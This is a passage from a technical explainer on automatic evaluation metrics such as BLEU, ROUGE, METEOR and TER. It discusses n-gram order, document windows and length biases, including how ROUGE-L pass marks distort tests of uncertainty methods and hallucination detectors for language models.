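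In the first group of faults, which were structural, the researchers removed, repeated or shuffled about a fifth of the sentences. With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, scored the original higher in 90–100% of cases. Accuracy fell as the windows grew. Dahan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the sound sentences in a window outweigh the faulty one. BLEU is also affected because it counts a matching n-gram wherever it occurs in the text. A misplaced sentence is compared with the wrong reference in a one-sentence window, but a nine-sentence window can also include the correct reference, so the sentence's n-grams match again.

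The second group of changes left each sentence acceptable but made the document less consistent, for example by switching between past tenses or replacing a repeated word with a synonym. A metric that detected inconsistency between sentences would do better with larger windows. BLEU's accuracy was well above chance even in the smallest windows, around 80% for the synonyms, and stayed flat as the windows grew. It was detecting a departure from the reference, which contained the original word in 56% of the synonym cases and the replacement in only 4.5%, and it would have penalized a harmless synonym just as much. Another alteration, splitting a sentence in two at a comma, was meant to be harmless, but in one-sentence windows BLEU, chrF and a third reference-based metric scored the result lower in 95–97% of cases.

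The study recommends windows of about three sentences, but this advice comes mainly from metrics that work without a reference, which begin to detect inconsistencies at that size. For BLEU, the results don't support using more than one sentence except to avoid zeros. The researchers tested the metrics on errors they had inserted, not against human ratings of whole documents, so the results show what the metrics can detect but not how well the scores track overall quality. The results do agree with the arithmetic, since a single changed word or serious mistake lowers the score less in a longer span.

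## Choosing the order of the n-grams

A changed word breaks more long n-grams than short ones, so a metric that counts longer n-grams gives lower scores at any text length. BLEU-1 can be twice as high as BLEU-4 for the same texts, and papers report both. The n-gram order also affects what the score measures, because single words carry no information about sentence structure.

### How fast precision falls

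Suppose that each word of a candidate matches the reference with probability q, independently of the other words. An n-gram matches only if all n of its words do, so the precision for order n is qⁿ. Without a brevity penalty, the geometric mean of the first N precisions is

$$\text{BLEU-}N=\left(q^{1+2+\dots+N}\right)^{1/N}=q^{(N+1)/2}$$

BLEU-4 is therefore q to the power 2.5.

| q | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | BLEU-4 |
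|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A text with 60% of its words right can have a BLEU-4 of 0.28. Higher-order n-grams also widen the differences between systems. When unigram precision drops by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, BLEU-4 drops by about half.

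If this model were exact, the system with the larger q would score higher at every n-gram order, so the choice of order would not affect the ranking. Rankings can change with the order only because real matches are not independent. The next table shows how much the arrangement of the matches affects the scores. Each candidate has 20 words, all different, and copies its reference except for four words.

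| Position of the four wrong words | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, words 9 to 12 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Independent, as in the model | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Spread out, words 4, 8, 12 and 16 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Adjacent wrong words affect many of the same n-grams. The block of four prevents seven of the 17 4-grams from matching, while the four scattered words prevent 16 from matching.

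In real texts, matching words tend to cluster. Many words come in set phrases such as "in front of", and a system that gets one word of the phrase right usually gets the rest. When a system leaves out a fact or describes something else, it misses a run of words. This clustering makes the precision of longer n-grams higher than the model predicts. In the example of the nurse and the blanket, the unigram precision is 0.75, from which the model predicts a 4-gram precision of 0.32, but the actual figure is 0.40.

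Stray word matches, by contrast, push bigram precision below the square of unigram precision. Words like "the" and "of" occur in almost any reference, but usually next to different words. Papineni and colleagues compare a good and a poor translation of one Chinese sentence against three references. The good one has a unigram precision of 17/18, which when squared predicts a bigram precision of 0.89, but only 10 of its 17 bigrams match (0.59). In the poor one, 8 of 14 words match, which predicts 0.33, but only 1 of 13 bigrams matches (0.08). Using several references widens this gap, because one word can match in the first reference and its neighbour in the second without the pair occurring in either.

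### What longer n-grams detect

A scrambled sentence keeps a perfect unigram score. "Blanket the a gave patient nurse the" has all seven words of "the nurse gave the patient a blanket" but none of its bigrams. A more plausible error is the earlier example "the patient gave the nurse a blanket". Its precisions are 7/7 for unigrams, 4/6 for bigrams and 0/5 for trigrams, so BLEU-1 is 1, BLEU-2 is 0.82 and BLEU-3 is 0. Long n-grams are unlikely to match without correct local syntax, because their words must appear in the same order with nothing between them.

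Fixed-length n-grams are one of several ways to take account of order. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), also proposed counting *skip-bigrams*, which are pairs of words in their original order with any number of words between them. ROUGE-S is the overlap of skip-bigrams. ROUGE-SU4, a common variant, limits the gap to four words and counts unigrams as well. Lin compares the variants on short sentences, with "police killed the gunman" as the reference:

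| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the same score to the first candidate and the last, in which the gunman does the killing. ROUGE-L distinguishes these two but gives the last two candidates the same score, because it counts only one common subsequence. Only ROUGE-S ranks all three in the order Lin considers right. Each sentence has only four words, though, so each of these differences in score comes from one or two matches.

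Papineni and colleagues argued that a translation that uses the same words (unigrams) as the references tends to be adequate, while longer matches account for fluency. As evidence for including longer n-grams, they scored a good human translator and a poor machine system on 127 sentences with four references each. The human's lead grew steadily from unigrams to 4-grams. They chose a maximum order of four because it correlated best with the ratings of their English-speaking judges, although three and five did about as well. The standard setting of N = 4 is therefore based on ratings of five systems for readability and fluency only.

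4-grams also measure fluency only over short spans. A 4-gram cannot contain both a subject and its verb if more than two words separate them. Suppose the two references are "the key to the old cabinet in the hall was missing" and "the keys to the old cabinet in the hall were missing". The candidate "the keys to the old cabinet in the hall was missing" is ungrammatical, but each of its 4-grams occurs in at least one reference, so its BLEU-4 is a perfect 1. With only the second reference, the wrong verb lowers the score by exactly as much as a harmless synonym in the same place would.

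### Do the scores track adequacy or fluency?

If longer matches account for fluency, a metric that includes them should agree with fluency ratings. Two studies in Gatt and Krahmer's survey conflict on this. Stent, Marge and Singhai (2005) found agreement with adequacy ratings but not with fluency ratings for computer-generated paraphrases. Reiter and Belz found roughly the opposite for weather forecasts in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009).

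Reiter and Belz studied wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, which have a tiny vocabulary and almost no syntax ("SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE"). In their first experiment, five programs wrote forecasts from the same facts for 21 dates, and the researchers added the forecasts that professionals had published. Nine people who regularly read such forecasts and 21 who did not gave each text a single score from 0 to 5 for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. Three meteorologists produced the references by rewriting the published forecasts.

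Across five metrics and both groups of readers, the correlations with the system averages ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 with the published forecasts included and from 0.34 to 0.89 without them. (Gatt and Krahmer give the range as 0.3 to 0.87, but in the article 0.874 is the correlation between the two groups of readers.) The published forecasts lower the correlations because the references are rewrites of them. Their BLEU-4 score was 0.95, far above any other, but the regular readers ranked them only third.

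In the second experiment, 14 regular readers saw the raw weather data and rated texts for 14 new dates separately for clarity and accuracy. Two of the seven types of text now came from systems that also chose which facts to report. The meteorologists wrote new references directly from the data. The table includes NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight.

| Texts compared | Rating | BLEU-4 | NIST | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
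|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven types | Clarity | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| All seven types | Accuracy | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.31 |
| Five types with the same facts | Clarity | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Five types with the same facts | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Reiter and Belz conclude that the metrics may serve, with caution, as a measure of language quality but not of content. The negative correlations with accuracy depend heavily on the two systems that chose their own facts. Readers rated these two the most accurate, but BLEU-4 ranked one fifth and the other last, presumably because they reported true facts that the reference writers had omitted or worded differently. Without these two systems, the correlations with accuracy are positive, though still lower than those with clarity.

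Each correlation in the table is computed from five or seven points. Reiter and Belz say that none of their correlations between metrics and ratings would be significant after a strict correction for the number of metrics they tried. They also regret that the metrics predicted clarity ratings better than accuracy ratings, because readers seem to care more about accuracy. In an earlier evaluation, when one forecast was easier to read and another more accurate, readers preferred the accurate one overall in 55% of cases and the readable one in 18%.

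A larger study also found that BLEU correlates more strongly with fluency than with adequacy. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization* (Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2010) used 305 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Programs regenerated them from grammatical analyses or replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from a dictionary. Two judges rated 2,114 of the results for adequacy and fluency. Smoothed BLEU had a correlation of 0.62 with fluency and 0.37 with adequacy.

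But most of that difference comes from the synonyms. Among the regenerated sentences, BLEU correlated almost equally with fluency (0.62) and adequacy (0.60). Among the synonym substitutions, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.14. Replacing a noun rarely makes a sentence ungrammatical but can wreck its meaning, as when "wage floor" became "wage story". BLEU counts one missing word whether or not the replacement preserves the meaning.

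The studies' findings can therefore all be correct for the texts they used. A metric measures distance from the reference, so its correlation with a rating depends on which faults increase that distance in the sample. In the paraphrase study, the only reference was the sentence the program was paraphrasing. Reiter and Belz suspect that the metrics mostly measured how little the program had changed. A barely altered sentence is likely to keep its meaning, which would explain the link with adequacy, but it does not necessarily read better than a paraphrase that changes more. Espinosa and colleagues add that those paraphrases varied much more than the sentences in their own study.

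The ratings also measured different things. A paraphrase is adequate if it means the same as the original sentence, which in that study was also the reference, while a forecast is accurate if it fits the weather data, whatever the reference includes. Overlap with the reference is therefore more likely to track ratings of paraphrase adequacy than ratings of forecast accuracy.

These experiments do not directly test the claim of Papineni and colleagues, which is about n-grams of different orders, because they compare whole metrics with ratings. A proper test would score the same texts separately with short and long n-grams and compare each set of scores with both kinds of rating.

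### Short and long n-grams on the same texts

A study of image captions comes closest to such a test. In *Comparing Automatic Evaluation Measures for Image Description* (2014), Elliott and Keller scored individual captions with unigram BLEU, smoothed BLEU-4 and three other metrics. One of these, METEOR, matches single words but also accepts synonyms and penalizes scattered matches. Another, TER, is the share of words that someone would have to edit to turn the candidate into the reference. A lower TER is better, so it should correlate negatively with human judgments of quality.

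Their larger dataset, Flickr8K, has five references per image. A program retrieved the candidate captions from a collection written by people, and three experts rated from 1 to 4 how correctly each caption described the image. In the smaller dataset, four versions of a template-filling program described 101 images. Crowd workers wrote three references for each image and rated the descriptions from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations with the correctness ratings.

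| Metric | Flickr8K (17,466 judgements) | Template captions (2,040 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram BLEU | 0.345 | 0.097 |
| Smoothed BLEU-4 | 0.429 | 0.177 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.435 | 0.188 |
| METEOR | 0.524 | 0.233 |
| TER | −0.279 | −0.044 |

Longer n-grams did better than unigrams at measuring the quality that unigrams are supposed to capture. One reason may be that a caption's meaning depends on which words belong together. "A man in a red hat with a dog" and "a dog in a red hat with a man" have the same unigrams but describe different pictures. On the other half of the claim, Elliott and Keller found no significant correlation between any of the metrics and the grammar ratings for the template captions. Sentences from a template may all have much the same grammar, which would leave little variation for a metric to detect.

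The unigram version of BLEU had no brevity penalty and the BLEU-4 version did, so some of BLEU-4's advantage could come from penalizing captions that were too short. Elliott and Keller left the penalty out because captioning papers at the time did the same. Their result is therefore a fair assessment of the score those papers reported, but a less certain one of unigrams themselves. METEOR's lead is another reason not to blame unigrams alone, since METEOR also starts from single words.

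On weather forecasts, however, shorter n-grams agreed slightly better with human readers. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006), Belz and Reiter analysed the first forecast experiment with two references, instead of the three in their later, longer article. BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 gave similar results except for one program, which picked its phrases at random in proportion to how often forecasters used them. Regular readers ranked this program third of five, and other readers ranked it second. BLEU-4 ranked it fourth, and only BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 ranked it as high as the readers did.

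That program varied its wording more than a program that always chose the most common phrase. Each unusual phrase lowers the score more at higher orders, even when readers don't mind it. Belz and Reiter found that all the metrics favoured systems that choose words by frequency alone, and the exception suggests that long n-grams make this bias worse.

They also tested ROUGE-4, which uses only 4-grams. It correlated with the regular readers' ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.79 for BLEU-4, and its scores for the five programs were between 0.08 and 0.32. ROUGE-4 measures recall and BLEU measures precision, so the two metrics differ in more than n-gram order. Still, a metric that uses only 4-grams discards most of the matches in a text of a dozen words, whereas BLEU-4 also counts shorter n-grams.

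In translation, Song and colleagues got better results from shorter n-grams when judging single sentences, where whether any 4-gram matches is partly luck. That luck averages out over a whole test set, such as the one Papineni and colleagues used when they chose n-grams of one to four words.

Lin tested ROUGE on summaries of different lengths from DUC, a series of evaluations organised by NIST, comparing each system's average ROUGE score with its average human score. The shortest summaries were about 10 words long and came from 14 systems, with 624 judged summaries from each. Summaries of single documents were about 100 words long and came from 12 systems one year and 14 the next. Summaries of several documents were up to 400 words long. Lin found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were among the variants that worked well for the 10-word summaries, while ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L were among those that worked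 well for the 100-word ones.

ROUGE-2 probably has the advantage on longer summaries because two 100-word texts on the same subject share many single words whether or not they make the same points, while a shared pair such as "interest rates" is better evidence of shared content. Fluency does not explain this advantage, because the human scores in these tests measured how much of a reference summary's content the candidate covered. A ten-word headline has only nine bigrams, and headline writers drop words and rearrange phrases freely, so a missing bigram is weak evidence that content is missing.

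### Picking an order and checking it

| Text | Typical length | 4-grams per text | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 10 words | 7 | ROUGE-1 with ROUGE-L |
| Caption | 10 to 12 words | 7 to 9 | BLEU-4 or ROUGE-SU4, not BLEU-1 alone |
| Sentence | 20 to 25 words | 17 to 22 | BLEU-4 over a test set, lower orders for single sentences |
| Long summary | 100 words or more | 97 or more | ROUGE-2, with ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L beside it |

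Captions and headlines are about equally long, but the advice for them differs because the caption study tested agreement on single texts, usually with several references, while the headline study tested averages over hundreds of summaries. Captions scored one at a time also need smoothing. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4 are established choices for long summaries because the DUC evaluations used them as their main automatic metrics. All of these choices work less well for a system that is good at unusual wording.

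The separate n-gram precisions, all four of which sacreBLEU prints next to the total score, show whether the order suits the data. An order is too high if its precision depends on only a few matches. For example, fifty captions of ten words contain 350 4-grams. If seven of them match, the 4-gram precision is 0.02. One more match would raise BLEU-4 by 3.4% if nothing else changed, so a difference of that size between two systems may be due to a single chance match.

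An n-gram order is probably too low if all the systems have nearly the same precision at that order but clearly different precisions at the next one or two. On Flickr8K, Elliott and Keller found that unigram scores were spread almost evenly over their range whatever rating the judges had given. Another warning sign is a bigram precision far below the square of the unigram precision, as in the Chinese translations above. In that case, the candidates share words with the references but use them in different places, and BLEU-1 overstates their similarity.

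The choice of n-gram order is hardest when it reverses the ranking of two systems. Suppose one 20-word candidate has three words that don't match the reference, at positions 5, 10 and 15, and another has four in a row, at positions 9 to 12. The first has higher unigram precision (0.85 to 0.80) but lower 4-gram precision (0.29 to 0.59). BLEU-1 therefore ranks the first candidate higher, while BLEU-4 ranks the second higher, by 0.69 to 0.54. If the three scattered words are synonyms and the block of four is a false statement, BLEU-1 ranks the better candidate first. If the scattered words are grammatical errors and the block is a sound paraphrase, BLEU-4 does. The precisions are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the texts to tell which candidate is better.

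## Comparing outputs whose lengths differ

The seven-word texts above lost most of their score because both the candidate and the reference were short. Scores are distorted differently when one is much longer than the other. A correct answer can score low because it is a full sentence and the reference is one word, and a summarizer can outscore a better one by writing more.

### How each score reacts to a mismatch

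Suppose a reference has 20 words, all different. The candidate is either the first part of the reference or the whole reference followed by words that aren't in it.

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 words | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| First 15 words | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| All 20 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 20, plus 10 others | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
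| All 20, plus 20 others | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The first three columns are for single words. Missing words lower recall but don't affect precision, while surplus words do the reverse. F1 is the same for a text half the reference's length and one twice its length. BLEU is lower for the shorter text because the brevity penalty is exponential.

Leaving out one word lowers BLEU more in a short sentence than in a long one. If the last word is missing, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 5/4), or 0.78, for a five-word sentence and e^(1 − 25/24), or 0.96, for a 25-word sentence. Leaving out the middle word also creates n-grams across the gap that the reference doesn't have, so BLEU-4 falls to 0.89 for the 25-word sentence and to 0 for the five-word one. In a pooled BLEU score, one missing word hardly matters, but a system whose output is 4% too short throughout loses about 4% of its score. Tuning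 on sentence-level BLEU+1 produced this kind of shortfall.

F1 looks more even-handed than BLEU, but it often rewards extra text. With M matching words, c words in the candidate and r in the reference, F1 is 2M/(c + r). Suppose the system adds k words, of which m are new matches. F1 rises whenever

$$\frac{m}{k}>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.40, adding a 20-word sentence raises the score if more than four of its words match. A sentence on roughly the right subject can get that many matches from "the", "of" and a name or two, as long as the reference still has unmatched copies of them. Once every word of the reference has a match, no further word can match, so each one added lowers F1. F1 therefore tends to favour short answers when the reference is a word or two, and long ones when it is a paragraph.

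### One-word references

Many question-answering datasets have references such as "1813" or "Paris". If a correct answer of m words contains the one reference word, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/m, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L F1}=\frac{2}{m+1}$$

Evaluators often set a pass mark on this score to judge answers right or wrong. With a one-word reference and a pass mark of 0.3, every correct answer of six or more words fails. At 0.5, every correct answer of four or more words fails, and a three-word answer scores exactly 0.5, so it passes only if the rule is "at least 0.5". For a reference of k words that all appear in the answer in the right order, the longest answer that reaches a pass mark t has k(2/t − 1) words, rounded down.

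| Words in reference | Longest passing answer at 0.3 | Longest passing answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 9 |
| 5 | 28 | 15 |

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Progress* that a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was just "1813", so the 12-word answer scores 0.15. In another of their examples, the model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 0.5. At a pass mark of 0.3, the wrong answer passes and the right one fails.

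Both pass marks are in common use. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list published evaluations that use 0.5 for ROUGE-L and one that uses 0.3 for a similar word-overlap F1. They explain that researchers first used these scores on systems trained on the dataset in question, which had learned to answer in the same format as the references. A general-purpose language model that has seen no examples won't necessarily answer in one word.

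### Paragraph-length answers

When references are long, the bias reverses. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ROUGE-L leaderboard for ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with paragraph-length answers. They then cut every answer to a fixed share of its length and scored it again. In a second version, they repeated the shortened text until it was as long as the original.

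| Share kept | Tokens | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Repetition recovers only 0.8 of the 7 points lost by cutting the answers to a tenth of their length. The score rises mostly because of new words, as the inequality above would suggest, rather than length itself. But new words can raise the score without answering the question. Copying the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation set, above two published systems that look up documents before answering, RAG (16.1) and BART + DPR (18.5). On the hidden test set, the copied question scored 16.9, above RAG (14.1) and just below BART + DPR (17.4).

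Krishna and colleagues took the longest human answer to each question and scored it against the other human answers. These answers averaged 21.2, lower than the system's 24.4. But when volunteers compared the two directly, they preferred the human answer in 68% of cases and the system's in 14%.

Length probably explains only part of the system's lead on the leaderboard. The rival systems' outputs weren't available, but a public demo of a similar model wrote about 59 words per answer. The winning system still scored 22.2 when its answers were cut to 56 tokens, so matching the lengths would remove roughly 2 points from its 6-point lead over BART + DPR. This estimate is rough because the demo and the leaderboard entry are different models.

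### Summarizers that choose their own length

When the organizers of summarization evaluations fixed the length of summaries, at 100 words for example, recall was a fair way to compare systems. Neural summarizers produce summaries of varying lengths, so in 2016 Nallapati and colleagues switched to F1 because it can penalize longer summaries. According to Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, the rest of the field followed without further discussion.

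Sun and colleagues tested whether F1 penalizes long summaries. They had four systems summarize news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset at a range of lengths, up to 300 words for the three simplest. Recall rose with length and precision fell. F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words and then declined slowly. The 16 systems they then re-examined wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, a range in which F1 was still rising. Even a program that picked sentences at random went from an F1 of 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85, a larger gain than those presented as successes in many papers of the time.

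Their remedy is to divide each system's F1 by the F1 of the random program at the same average length.

| System | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random program's F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.52 |
| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
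| Latent extractive, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |

Using an article's first three sentences as its summary was known to be a hard baseline to beat. This baseline scores higher on plain F1 than the pointer-generator, a neural system that can copy words from the article, but lower on the ratio. The compressed version of the latent extractive system scores well below the original on plain F1 but well above it on the ratio.

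The second reversal is less convincing than the first. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short summaries can more easily achieve a high ratio over random summaries of the same length than long ones can. Subtracting the random score instead of dividing by it leaves the compressed system ahead of the original by only 0.117 to 0.113. The pointer-generator beats the three opening sentences under both methods, with scores of 0.112 and 0.105 after subtraction.

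They decided against a length penalty like BLEU's because it assumes the reference has the ideal length. That is often reasonable for a translation, but an article has no single correct summary length.

Longer summaries may also score higher because they are better. To separate the two explanations, Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, shuffled machine summaries among articles and scored each against the reference for a different story. Any remaining link between length and score could not then reflect how well the summary covered its article. On CNN/DailyMail, moving a summary up by a tenth of the length ranking raised ROUGE-1 by 0.72 points out of 100 with the correct pairing and by 0.46 with the shuffled one, compared with 0.39 and 0.03 for ROUGE-2. More than half of the ROUGE-1 gain, but almost none of the ROUGE-2 gain, therefore appears even when the summary is about a different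 story. This favors ROUGE-2 for news summaries, but on a dataset of how-to articles, 0.44 points of its 1.10-point gain remained after shuffling.

People also rate longer summaries as more informative. When Sun and colleagues showed raters the opening sentences of articles, up to a limit of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, the average rating for informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. A correction that removes the whole effect of length will therefore also remove some differences in quality. Guo and Vosoughi found that dividing by the score of a program that selects sentences at random reduced agreement with human ratings of coherence for five of 14 metrics. Their own correction, a statistical model that estimates what each summary would have scored at its reference's length, reduced agreement for only one. But they chose how strongly to apply it using the same human ratings,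 and random selection isn't meant to control for coherence.

ROUGE scores for summaries written by large language models show the same rise and fall with length. In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo wrote very short summaries after seeing examples of a chosen length. Its ROUGE-1 score was 70.1 when the summaries averaged 7 words, 75.5 at 11 words and 67.7 at 16.

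### When two measures share a length bias

A length bias can do more damage when a study uses the overlap score as an intermediate step rather than the final result, as some tests of uncertainty methods do. *Uncertainty methods* estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. To test one, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they often label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score falls below a threshold. They then compute the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen right answer a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

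Santilli and colleagues show that the result is misleading if the uncertainty method and the correctness score both depend on length. An invented example with round numbers makes the steps visible:

1. Half the answers are right and half are wrong. Half are long and half are short, and length has nothing to do with being right.
2. The correctness score fails every long answer and judges the short ones perfectly. The "right" pile then holds only short right answers. The "wrong" pile holds equal numbers of long right, long wrong and short wrong answers.
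3. Method A looks only at length and calls longer answers more uncertain. It is useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5. But two thirds of the "wrong" pile is long, and there it always ranks the pair as the labels require. Its measured AUROC is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.83.
4. Method B ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.8. A third of the "wrong" pile is really right, and against those answers it can do no better than chance. Its measured AUROC is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.70.

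The useless method comes out ahead of the good one.

Errors unrelated to the uncertainty method do much less harm. Let A be the true AUROC and Â the measured one. If u is the share of the "right" pile that is really right, and v the share of the "wrong" pile that is really wrong, the result that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

$$\hat A-\tfrac12=(u+v-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

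Every method's score moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the methods' ranking stays the same as long as u + v exceeds 1. With a shared bias, the factor is no longer the same for every method.

Real uncertainty methods depend on length. One of the simplest multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers nearly always look more uncertain. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on the answers of four models to questions from four datasets. Answer length had a rank correlation of −0.9 with this product, −0.6 with reaching a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, and about zero with the verdict of an LLM judge. Counting the tokens in an answer was competitive with the real methods when ROUGE-L or a similar score was used to label answers as correct or incorrect, but it came last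 when the judge labelled them.

Four people judged whether each of 450 answers was equivalent to the reference, to help decide which labels to believe. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Correctness score | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
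| ROUGE-L F1, pass mark 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, pass mark 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |

The models were told to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", and a complete sentence compared with a reference of a few words almost never scores 0.5 or higher. Lowering the threshold helps overall, but no single threshold suits every dataset. On TriviaQA (quiz questions), kappa was above 0.4 at a threshold of 0.1 and below 0.1 at 0.3. On SimpleQA (short factual questions), kappa was 0.10 to 0.13 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3.

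The LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.83 to 0.86). But all 450 answers came from one model, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. Under the guidelines, annotators were also supposed to accept extra detail as long as the meaning stayed the same. The labels therefore show which scores can remain unaffected by length when length doesn't matter, but they don't reflect the preferences of users who want a short answer.

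### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison on *hallucination detectors*, which try to spot answers that a model has made up. They used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three question-answering datasets, and labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a pass mark of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge. The largest changes came from Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, when the prompt contained no example answers:

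| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of the model's internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of activations across several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average improbability of the tokens) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings across several answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

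With ROUGE labels, no detector in the study outperformed answer length in this comparison. Semantic entropy ranked last of these five with ROUGE labels but first with the judge's labels.

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is the fall in perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584, calculated as a share of the lower number. Most readers would understand a drop as a share of the starting score, here the one with ROUGE labels, which makes it 31%. It is also the largest drop among the published detectors. Some scores rose when the judge replaced ROUGE, such as perplexity's score for Llama on TriviaQA, which went from 0.733 to 0.789.

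Most of Mistral's correct answers to NQ-Open scored below the ROUGE pass mark. The judge rated 39.0% of its answers correct, but only 7.8% passed by ROUGE. The prompt had asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", so asking for brevity isn't enough to make the pass mark reliable.

Putting five short example answers in the prompt works better, and it also shows how a length mismatch can reverse a conclusion. For Llama on the same questions, the examples raised accuracy from 24.2% to 28.1% by ROUGE but lowered it from 43.2% to 29.2% by the judge, so anyone who looked only at ROUGE would have concluded that the examples helped. With the examples, the two measures nearly agree because the answers look like the references. But the model also refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions, up from 139, and the extra refusals are about enough to explain the judge's lower figure.

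Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed that 73.6% of the answers flagged by the judge were hallucinations, compared with 40.1% of those flagged by ROUGE. Both methods caught 95.7% of the hallucinations, so they differ only in false alarms. Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary data. Santilli's team labelled a random sample of 450 answers, which is better evidence and supports the same conclusion.

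The researchers also duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. The likely reason is again the one-word reference. Doubling a correct five-word answer cuts its ROUGE-L F1 from 0.33 to 0.18, so the answer is now labeled wrong, and a detector that is sensitive to length scores higher for flagging it.

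The made-up answers here tended to be longer, so length alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.634, even with the judge's labels. A detector may legitimately use length, but it should outperform a word count.

### Controls for length

The easiest control is to report the average length of each system's outputs and of the references, and preferably the spread as well. sacreBLEU prints the brevity penalty and the ratio of candidate length to reference length beside each score. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that each output matches its reference in length.

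A length-only baseline shows how much of a score a system could get without doing the task. For an uncertainty method or a hallucination detector, the baseline is the number of tokens in the answer. For a summarizer, it is a random selection of sentences with the same total length, and for paragraph-length answers, it is the question copied several times. If a new method does no better than its baseline, the experiment provides no evidence that its score reflects more than length.

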